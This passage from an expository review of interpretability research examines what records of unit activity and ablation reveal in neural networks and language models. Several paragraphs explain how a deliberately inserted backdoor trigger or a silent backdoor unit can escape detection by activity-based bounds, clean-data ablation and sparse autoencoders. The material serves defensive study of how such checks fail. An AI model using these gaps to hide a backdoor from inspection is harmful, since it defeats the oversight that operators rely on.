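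An alternative is to record the full list of unit outputs for each training input and measure how far a new list lies from the nearest recorded ones. One form of surprise adequacy, which Dong and colleagues included among their measures, works this way. It can catch unusual combinations of outputs that are individually normal, but it doesn't remove the problem in the small network. The correct answer is "yes" for the image (0.95, 0.0501) and "no" for (0.95, 0.0499). The network gives "no" for both, with almost identical unit outputs, so no reasonable cut-off on distance can separate them.

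### Warning and explaining

An alarm works if unusual unit activity occurs often enough with errors, and rarely enough with correct answers, on the inputs the network will receive. The unusual activity doesn't have to cause the errors, but its correlation with them has to hold when the inputs change, and an attacker will try to break that correlation.

An explanation requires evidence of how the unit affects the answer. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth unit to the small network, with the same incoming weights and bias as unit 1 but an outgoing weight of zero. Its output leaves the recorded range on the same images as unit 1's, so an alarm could use it in place of unit 1 and catch the same mistakes. But the new unit has no effect on any answer, so deleting it would correct none of those mistakes. The engineer can't tell the two units apart from a record of their activity, and has to look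 at the outgoing weights or intervene on each unit to find out which one affects the answers.

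## Language models: what a record of firing reveals

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran text through OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and recorded only whether each hidden unit fired on each token. OPT uses ReLU, so they didn't need a cut-off to decide which units were inactive.

### Dead units in the first half of the network

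The search for dead units covered more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, court documents, medical abstracts and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the units never fired. Nearly all the dead units were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead units, and their live units fired less often.

Li and colleagues found no dead units in the T5 layer they checked, although only about 3% of T5's units fire on an average token. Their sample was about 50 times smaller, which makes a unit more likely to look dead, so sample size can't explain why they found none.

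Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with simple patterns such as individual words. The number of these patterns is limited, so a wide layer can have a separate unit for many of them and still have units left over. But the OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead units. It differs from the rest of the family in applying layer normalisation after each block of the network instead of before it. This design difference may matter as much as the patterns in the text, but it's hard to be sure from only one such model.

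### Units that detect a token

The same kind of record, on about 5 million tokens, also identified units that respond to particular tokens. The selection rule has three steps.

1. Keep the units for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of firings.
2. For each of these units, list the tokens on which it fires at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Keep the unit if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

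Suppose a unit fires on 790 of the 800 appearances of "weather", on 195 of the 200 appearances of "Weather", and 15 times on other tokens, for a total of 1,000 firings. It passes. If it instead fired on 180 of the appearances of "Weather" and 30 times on other tokens, it would fail, because step 2 would drop "Weather" and "weather" accounts for only 79% of the firings.

In the largest model, 5,351 units qualify as token detectors. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the whole model covers more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't.

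### Units that track position

Other units respond to where a token stands in the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a unit fires. If fₚ is the share of texts in which the unit fires at position p, and f is its overall firing rate, then

score = average over p of [ fₚ ln(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) ln((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

The selected units scored above 0.05 on texts of 2,048 tokens. A unit scores 0 if it fires equally often at every position, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten units fire in alternating ranges of positions and together cover the whole text. The larger models have no units with this pattern and seem to track exact position less closely.

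The rule can miss units whose firing depends entirely on position. Under the formula, a unit that fires only at the first ten positions scores just 0.03 or so. Voita and colleagues noticed units that fire only at the first few positions while they were looking for dead ones. Anyone who recorded activity only from the middle of long documents would have counted those units as dead.

### What the detectors do

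Voita and colleagues also had to examine the detectors' outgoing weights to find out how the detectors affect the model's prediction. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. When a unit fires, the model multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by its output and adds the result to the list. Comparing the outgoing weights with the numbers that represent each word in the vocabulary shows which next words the unit makes more or less likely.

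One unit that detects "title" promotes "holder" and "holders" and suppresses "title" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors also suppress the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing information about the current word on the way to predicting the next one.

The firing record alone couldn't have shown this, and even the weights show only a unit's direct effect, which later layers may strengthen or cancel.

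### How much "never fired" supports

Voita and colleagues leave open whether their dead units can never fire or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a unit fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it stays silent for n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is an upper bound with 95% confidence:

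(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 20 million tokens, the bound is 1.5 firings in 10 million tokens. At that rate, a unit would fire about 150,000 times in a trillion tokens, and about 27,000 times in the 180 billion tokens that Voita and colleagues give as the size of OPT's training data.

This bound applies to one unit chosen in advance. In a layer of 36,000 units, a few may stay silent by chance even though their firing rates are above the bound. To cover all of them at once with 95% confidence, the bound must rise to ln(36,000 ÷ 0.05) ÷ n, or about 6.7 in 10 million.

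Text also violates the independence assumption. Words recur within a document and neighbouring tokens share a topic, so a unit's firings tend to cluster. Suppose the sample consists of 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a unit fires only in documents about one obscure subject, on 20 tokens in each. Although the sample contains 20 million tokens, it gives only 20,000 independent chances to see the unit fire. Zero firings are then compatible with up to 1.5 such documents in 10,000, or 3 firings per million tokens. This is 20 times the simple bound and would allow 3 million firings in a trillion tokens.

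Both calculations also assume that future text resembles the sample. An attacker inserts a backdoor's trigger deliberately rather than drawing it at random from Wikipedia or Reddit, so the bound doesn't apply to the trigger.

The weights could show that some units can never fire. In every OPT model except the one with 350 million parameters, layer normalisation comes just before the hidden layer and rescales its input to a fixed length, √d for a list of d numbers (ignoring a learned adjustment that one can fold into the weights). The largest possible input sum is therefore the length of the unit's weight list times √d, plus the bias. With 768 numbers per token, √d is 27.7, so a unit with a weight list of length 0.1 and a bias of −3 has a maximum of about −0.2 and can't fire on any text. A unit with a positive maximum might still never fire, because real text might never produce an input that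 makes the sum positive.

### Inactive on one example, active on the next

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) found far fewer permanently inactive units in BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model. They gave it each test example in ten languages and called a unit "non-activated" if its output was zero or negative at the last token in all ten versions. On a test of factual knowledge, under 10% of the units that were inactive on one example stayed inactive across the whole test set. Within a single input, fewer than 0.8% were inactive on every token. They conclude that engineers should be careful about removing units that look inactive.

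BLOOMZ must have far fewer persistently inactive units than those early OPT layers, even though Wang and colleagues' main test looked only at last tokens, which gave each unit fewer chances to fire. Voita and colleagues report dead units as a share of the whole layer, while Wang and colleagues report them as a share of the units inactive on one example, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. If 70% of a layer is dead and 97% is inactive on a given token, then 72% of the inactive units are dead.

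The models differ in several ways that could matter. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists BLOOM, on which BLOOMZ is based, among the models that use GELU. An "inactive" GELU unit can still affect the next layer, and it usually gets some gradient, so training can reactivate it. BLOOMZ-7B is also much smaller than the largest OPT model, and in OPT the share of dead units grows with model size. Neither group tested which difference is responsible.

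### When units die during training

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tracked when units stopped firing during training, which can't be determined from the finished model alone. Their model had six layers of 32,768 ReLU units, and they counted a unit as used if it fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

In the first layer, 97% of units fired in the first batch but only 13% at the end. In the last layer, the share rose from 87.5% to 95.6%.

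Wild and Anderson found that few units died in the first 8,000 steps, which include the peak learning rate, and that deaths rose steeply afterwards. A common explanation is that units die by accident when an unusual batch changes their weights too much, but most deaths should then occur when weight updates are largest. Wild and Anderson take the timing, together with the differences between layers, as evidence that the deaths follow from how training builds up the model's features.

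Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001 raised the share of first-layer units in use from 13% to 37%, so step size does seem to play a part. But raising the rate to 0.005 also increased the share, to 20%. The timing is evidence against the simplest explanation in which units become inactive by accident, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Wild and Anderson also tested whether the silent units were still needed. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they took one batch and permanently silenced every unit that hadn't fired in it, about 30% of the total. Accuracy over the rest of training was statistically no different. When they silenced the same share of units at random, performance collapsed.

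However, a single batch is a small sample, and a unit that fires on average once in 8,192 tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in it. Losing such units might hardly change average accuracy but could still affect accuracy on rare words. The model also kept training on the same kind of text, so the test doesn't measure plasticity on a new task.

Counting the live units also didn't reveal how many the model needed. Wild and Anderson trained a second model, giving each layer only as many units as the same layer of the first model had ended up using. The second model left a similar share of its units silent and performed substantially worse than the first. Its first layer used 1,364 of its 7,455 units. If the first model had simply had too many units, the second should have used nearly all of its own.

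### Counts in newer models

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports more dead units in the early layers of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, but consistently few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It suggests that these three families have few because they use the SiLU function. That is plausible, but a SiLU unit almost never outputs exactly zero, so a test for exact zeros would find few dead units in these models even if many units contributed nothing.

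Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, used a test that suits smooth functions better. They studied Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for training language models. Muon adjusts a layer's whole table of weights together, and a unit with small gradients can receive a small share of each update. The unit then learns little and may keep receiving small updates. They counted a unit as dead if its share of the update was below 1% of the average for both of its sets of incoming weights and its typical output was below 5% of the layer's median.

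In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters and a gated GELU function, about 1.1% of units (5,630 of 524,288) were dead by this test, most of them in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, a newer model with 33.4 billion parameters, about 28.6% of the units in the first layer were dead. Its other layers are split into many small blocks, and only some of the blocks run on each token. The researchers found no dead units in those layers, as their explanation predicts.

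More than 99% of the dead units were the same ones on web text, code and mathematics. Dewulf and colleagues infer that these units contribute little to the model and are not specialized for some other kind of text. But a unit could respond to something rare in all three collections. If it outputs 10 on one token in a million and zero otherwise, its root-mean-square output is 0.01. In a layer where the median is 1, that is well under the 5% limit. The researchers describe this part of the study as preliminary.

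Their evidence on the cause is stronger. When they changed the optimiser in their own training runs to give every unit in a layer an update of equal size, the dead units disappeared. This tests the role of training more directly than looking at when units die.

Preventing dead units didn't guarantee a better model. At 1.1 billion parameters, models trained with Muon averaged 56.0 on eight standard benchmarks. Models trained with a simple correction that eliminated dead units averaged 55.5, while those trained with Aurora, a more elaborate correction that also prevents them, averaged 57.2. These benchmarks measure ordinary performance, not robustness to noise or attack.

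Dead units are also common in newer models trained to be sparse. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) used an L1 penalty on unit activity, and at the recommended strength over 30% of units were dead, meaning silent for one training step of about a million tokens. The table shows how much these counts depend on the sample. Its bound is calculated as if tokens were independent.

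| Study | Test for a dead unit | Share dead | Highest firing rate compatible with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Zero on over 20 million tokens | Over 70% in some layers | 1 in 6.7 million |
| *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* | Zero on about 1 million tokens | Over 30% | 1 in 330,000 |
| Wild and Anderson | Zero on 8,192 tokens | 87% in the first layer, 4% in the last | 1 in 2,700 |
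| Dewulf and colleagues | Small output and small updates | 1.1% of Rnj-1 | No bound, since the output need not be zero |

### Silent features in the observing tool

Sparse autoencoders also have silent units, usually called dead features. Many autoencoders keep only the k strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. In these autoencoders, a feature can be dead because its input sum is always negative, or because the sum is sometimes positive but the feature is never among the k strongest.

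Simon and colleagues trace both kinds of death to the offset, the same quantity that Norton linked to dead units in game-playing agents. When the offset is large, the same few features win on every input. For an autoencoder with n features, their approximation for the share dead at the start of training is

P(dead) ≈ Φ(t − C ÷ offset)

where C is again about 4.26 and t is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability k/n. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is about 2.42. AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, has an offset of about 15, for which the formula gives 98%. Simon and colleagues found 98% dead at the start of training on AlphaFold3's activations, and subtracting the mean activation reduced this to under 5%.

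These features can be dead even when the model contains more concepts for them to represent. On another protein model, ESM3, an autoencoder with 8,192 features and no mean subtraction had features matching 73 of 187 known biological concepts. An autoencoder with only 2,048 features matched 100 when the mean was subtracted, so ESM3's activations already contained concepts that the larger autoencoder had missed.

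The number of dead features also depends on the autoencoder's settings. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained autoencoders with 9,216 features on numerical representations of text from a Gemini model. With 64 features active at a time, 29% were dead, and with 256 active, 4% were. Adding a training term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss cut the 29% to 0.4%. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites an autoencoder with 34 million features, about 65% of which were dead. It also cites one for GPT-4 with 16 million features, where similar measures kept the dead share to 7%.

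Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used no such aids. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, 80% to 88% of the 131,072 features were dead in autoencoders that kept only the k strongest. Their own method, which changes the penalties on the features, left 39% to 55% dead but reconstructed the activations less accurately. With about 128 features active, it accounted for 47% of their variance, compared with 66% for the standard design. An autoencoder with fewer dead features can therefore represent the model less faithfully.

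Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that some features stayed inactive because the roughly 400 million training tokens contained too few examples of what those features might have represented. An autoencoder could lack a feature for a rare phrase or a backdoor's trigger for the same reason, even if the language model responds strongly to it.

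## Removing and switching on units: what observation misses

A record of which units or features fire can't show what the model would have done if they hadn't fired. Finding that out requires an intervention, usually ablation, which sets a unit's output to zero. With ablation we can answer some questions that we can't answer from a record, but ablation can also fail to show what a unit does.

### Three small networks

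Suppose three networks each receive one number x between 0 and 1. Every hidden unit outputs x, and the networks differ only in how they compute the final output from these units.

| Final output | Input x | Normal result | One unit set to zero | A different intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + 0 × h₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 (h₂ set to 0) | 1 (h₂ set to any value) |
| h₁ + h₂, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (h₁ or h₂ set to 0) | 0 (both set to 0) |
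| 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 (h set to 0) | 0 (h set to 1) |

Setting the unit to zero leaves the output at 1 in every row, but for different reasons.

In the h₁ + 0 × h₂ network, both units fire equally strongly, so a record of their activity can't show which one affects the output. Ablation can, because setting h₁ to zero changes the output to 0, while setting h₂ to zero leaves it unchanged. In this case, it is correct to conclude that h₂ doesn't matter.

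The same conclusion would be wrong for the network with the cap. Removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates all of the network's information about x. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would miss this. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since a layer of 3,072 units has about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion groups of three.

In the 1 − h network, the unit already outputs zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. But the network outputs 1 only because the unit is inactive, and the researcher has to switch the unit on to see this. Unit 1 in the verification example likewise mattered only once an attacker had activated it.

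### Removing units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how much image classifiers depend on individual units. They fixed the output of one unit at zero, then of more and more units in random order, and recorded how accuracy fell. (In convolutional networks, a unit was again a whole filter.)

Some of the networks had learned from images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As units were removed, these networks lost accuracy on their training images faster than networks trained on true labels. Adding random noise to their units' outputs also harmed them more. Among 200 networks with the same design and correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, resistance to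 removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

This resistance is robustness to internal damage, and Morcos and colleagues compared it with accuracy on ordinary images, not on corrupted or attacked ones. It can also arise when a network stores the same information in several units, which can protect it against dropout, a training method that silences a random share of units at each step. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels with dropout withstood removals up to roughly that share but broke down soon beyond it. Morcos and colleagues had expected this because dropout can encourage such duplication.

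They also tested whether a unit's activity predicts its importance. If a unit's average output is m on the class that excites it most and r on all other classes, then

selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r)

A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that fires only on cats has a selectivity of 1. Selective units were not the most important ones. The rank correlation between selectivity and the harm from removing a unit was 0.095 in the digit networks and −0.428 in networks for small colour photographs. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers.

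Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed single units from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing one that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone reduced accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%.

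The worst-hit class out of 365 will look bad partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each of which mixes all the units in a layer. Removing single units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random directions did. A unit's selectivity also predicted this damage well. Both groups' results can therefore be true, because a selective unit may matter a great deal to one class but hardly affect the average across classes.

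This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that delete inactive units and report only average accuracy, such as Wild and Anderson's. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found units that mattered to most classes, units that mattered to particular classes, and units that didn't seem to matter. The last group could include units that have a duplicate elsewhere in the network, or units that the test images never activated.

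### Meanings that change with the data

Researchers often guess a unit's meaning from the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT with sentences from four collections. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final-layer representation of a sentence, which can be negative, unlike the outputs of ReLU units.

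Among questions from Quora, those with the highest values for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences with the highest values began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they described a character taking something out of a bag or pocket. Someone who had looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear but misleading explanation of the neuron.

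To see how common this was, annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. But both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated a random mixture of neurons. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

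Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also differed widely in how readily they found patterns.

A few links between neurons and words seem to be general, but most of those found in one collection don't carry over to all the others. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would give 1.7% in one collection and far less in all four.

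### Testing written explanations

A written explanation of a unit can make testable predictions. Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored highest in that work.

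The first test was whether each unit fired when its explanation implied that it should. On average, a unit fired on 64% of the phrases that matched its explanation, and only 50% of the phrases it fired on matched the explanation. One unit, explained as responding to days of the week, fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

These explanations had scored well because the original test used only ten texts per unit, five that activated the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of texts contain "2001", there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the test would usually miss the mistake even though half of the explanation is wrong.

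Huang and colleagues then tested whether the units affect the model's answers in the way the explanations suggest. For a unit said to represent years, the test works like this:

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the unit's output.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the unit's output with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

Replacing a unit's value with one from another input can switch a silent unit on, which setting it to zero cannot do. On most tasks, swapping values in groups of units chosen by their explanations had no more effect than doing so in groups chosen at random. Explanations that mentioned numbers did somewhat better. Swapping a single unit's value did not change the model's behaviour as predicted on any task tested.

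### When later layers compensate

In the network with the cap, both duplicate units are active from the start. In a language model, parts that were doing something else may also change their behaviour when another part is removed, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from a model with 7 billion parameters, replacing the layer's output with what it had produced on other prompts. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain player plays, and measured how much each removal changed the score of the model's preferred next token. The amount a layer itself adds to this score is its direct effect. If removing a layer also disrupted later layers, the score should fall by at least the layer's direct effect.

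Removing a layer usually lowered the token's score by less than the layer had added to it. When an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, was removed, a later attention layer often added more to the score. Some later layers of hidden units had been lowering the score, and they now lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes offset about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 2.0 to the score would lower it by only about 0.6.

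Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary text in several families of models when they removed single attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer. They define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the removed head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. In some cases it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model's prediction improved without the head.

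When an attention head is removed, individual hidden units make up for part of its effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B and, for each token, found the unit in the last hidden layer that compensated most. On over 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, that single unit, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of the head's effect. The units that compensate change from text to text. In a smaller model, no unit was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

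Some parts of a network may do little until another part is removed. Rushing and Nanda describe how Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) found attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name into the answer, and "backup" heads that take over when the usual ones are removed. The backup heads contribute little to that task in the intact model, so a record of their activity during the task would make them look unimportant. On a wider range of text, they sometimes copy names even when no heads have been removed.

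Neither group measured self-repair after removing a single hidden unit, so its size in that case is uncertain. At least for attention heads, a small effect from ablation is weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

### What to put in a unit's place

Part of the apparent repair is a side effect of the removal. Before a language model calculates its final scores, it rescales its internal numbers to a fixed overall magnitude. Removing a head usually lowers their magnitude before this step, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose a token's score is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the model has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect in many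 layers.

The size of this distortion depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head of a small model contributed most, rescaling enlarged the remaining numbers on 100% when the researchers replaced the head's output with zeros, 98.75% when they used its average output, and 90.66% when they used its output on unrelated text. Replacing another head's output with zeros sometimes raised the right token's score even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either avoiding zeros or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

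Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in their classifiers, where setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that zero is a normal output for a ReLU unit, while the average may be a value the unit never produces. For example, a unit that outputs 0 on nine images and 10 on the tenth has an average of 1, which it doesn't output on any of them.

The 1 − h network also gives a different result under each method. With x at 0, setting h to zero leaves the output at 1. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of h is 0.5, and using that value lowers the output to 0.5. Using the value of h from another input, such as x = 0.9, lowers the output to 0.1. Averages and values from other inputs can therefore reveal a unit whose inactivity affects the output, provided the unit fires on some of the data. If it never does, as with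 a backdoor unit tested on clean images, its average and its values on other inputs are all zero.

The researcher can still choose a positive value directly, but a large enough value can disrupt almost any network, and it may be higher than any real input could produce. The result is more convincing if the researcher can also find a valid input that drives the unit to that value.

### What observation is good for

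Observation takes much less compute than intervention. A single run of a text through GPT-2 XL is enough to record all of its roughly 300,000 units, whereas ablating them one at a time takes one run per unit. Researchers can use the recordings to narrow down the candidates, then test the few that remain by intervention.

Records of a unit's activity can also help predict what happens when it is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class's accuracy would drop most after a unit's removal, using only measures of the unit's activity, such as its selectivity. On units from two networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 38% to 39% of the time. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, though always guessing a common answer would do somewhat better.

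Huang and colleagues' experiment provides even stronger support for using records of activity, although the units' written explanations failed. They chose units by these explanations, and separately chose units that were active on words for the concept and inactive on other words. Swapping the values of units chosen by activity changed the model's answers far more often than swapping those of units chosen by explanation or at random. In the first layer, the 20% of units with the strongest match accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

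Comparing activity recorded under two conditions helped, and Li, Han and colleagues' backdoor defence worked the same way. But even a good comparison covers only the conditions the researcher thought to include.

### Single units, groups and learned features

If single units rarely control an answer, they may be the wrong thing to explain. Because of superposition, one unit can take part in many features, and one feature can involve many units. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained a weighted sum of several units' outputs to detect whether a phrase fitted an explanation, and scored it from 0 to 1 based on both false positives and false negatives.

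| Units combined | Chosen by explanation | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Sixteen random units did almost as well as sixteen units with matching explanations, so information about a concept seems to be available in many places in a layer. But even if a researcher can read it from certain units, the model may not use those units to produce its answer.

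In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed groups of units from 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and tested the effects in six languages. They count any row or column of a model's weight matrices as a unit, including those in attention layers. They call a unit "activated" if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set amount, whether or not it fires in the usual sense. Units that were consistently activated for a language often made up less than 1% of the model. Removing them ruined the model's ability to predict text, while removing the same number of random units barely changed it.

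This shows that a small group of units can be essential, but the comparison with random units is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers selected the units for the large effect of removing them and measured the damage on text from the same collection. Their test would also overlook either of the duplicate units in the network with the cap. Chen and colleagues also suggest that units shared by all six languages support abstract thought. Within families of similar models, the models with a larger proportion of shared units were better at multilingual tasks, with an average correlation of 0.92. But one family has only three models, and a high correlation among three points can easily arise by chance.

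Sparse autoencoder features might make better explanations than units. But in Chaudhry and colleagues' tests, the standard sparse autoencoder missed about a third of the variance in the model's activity, and whatever drives a particular answer might be in that third. An explanation based on units doesn't have this problem.

None of these experiments compares units and autoencoder features on equal terms. To do so, researchers would need to choose a behaviour, change equal numbers of units and features, and compare how well each set predicts what the model does on new inputs. They would also have to count the activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce as part of the feature-based explanation. Even then, an explanation with fewer features wouldn't necessarily be simpler, because a single feature in a layer of 3,072 units can involve all of them.
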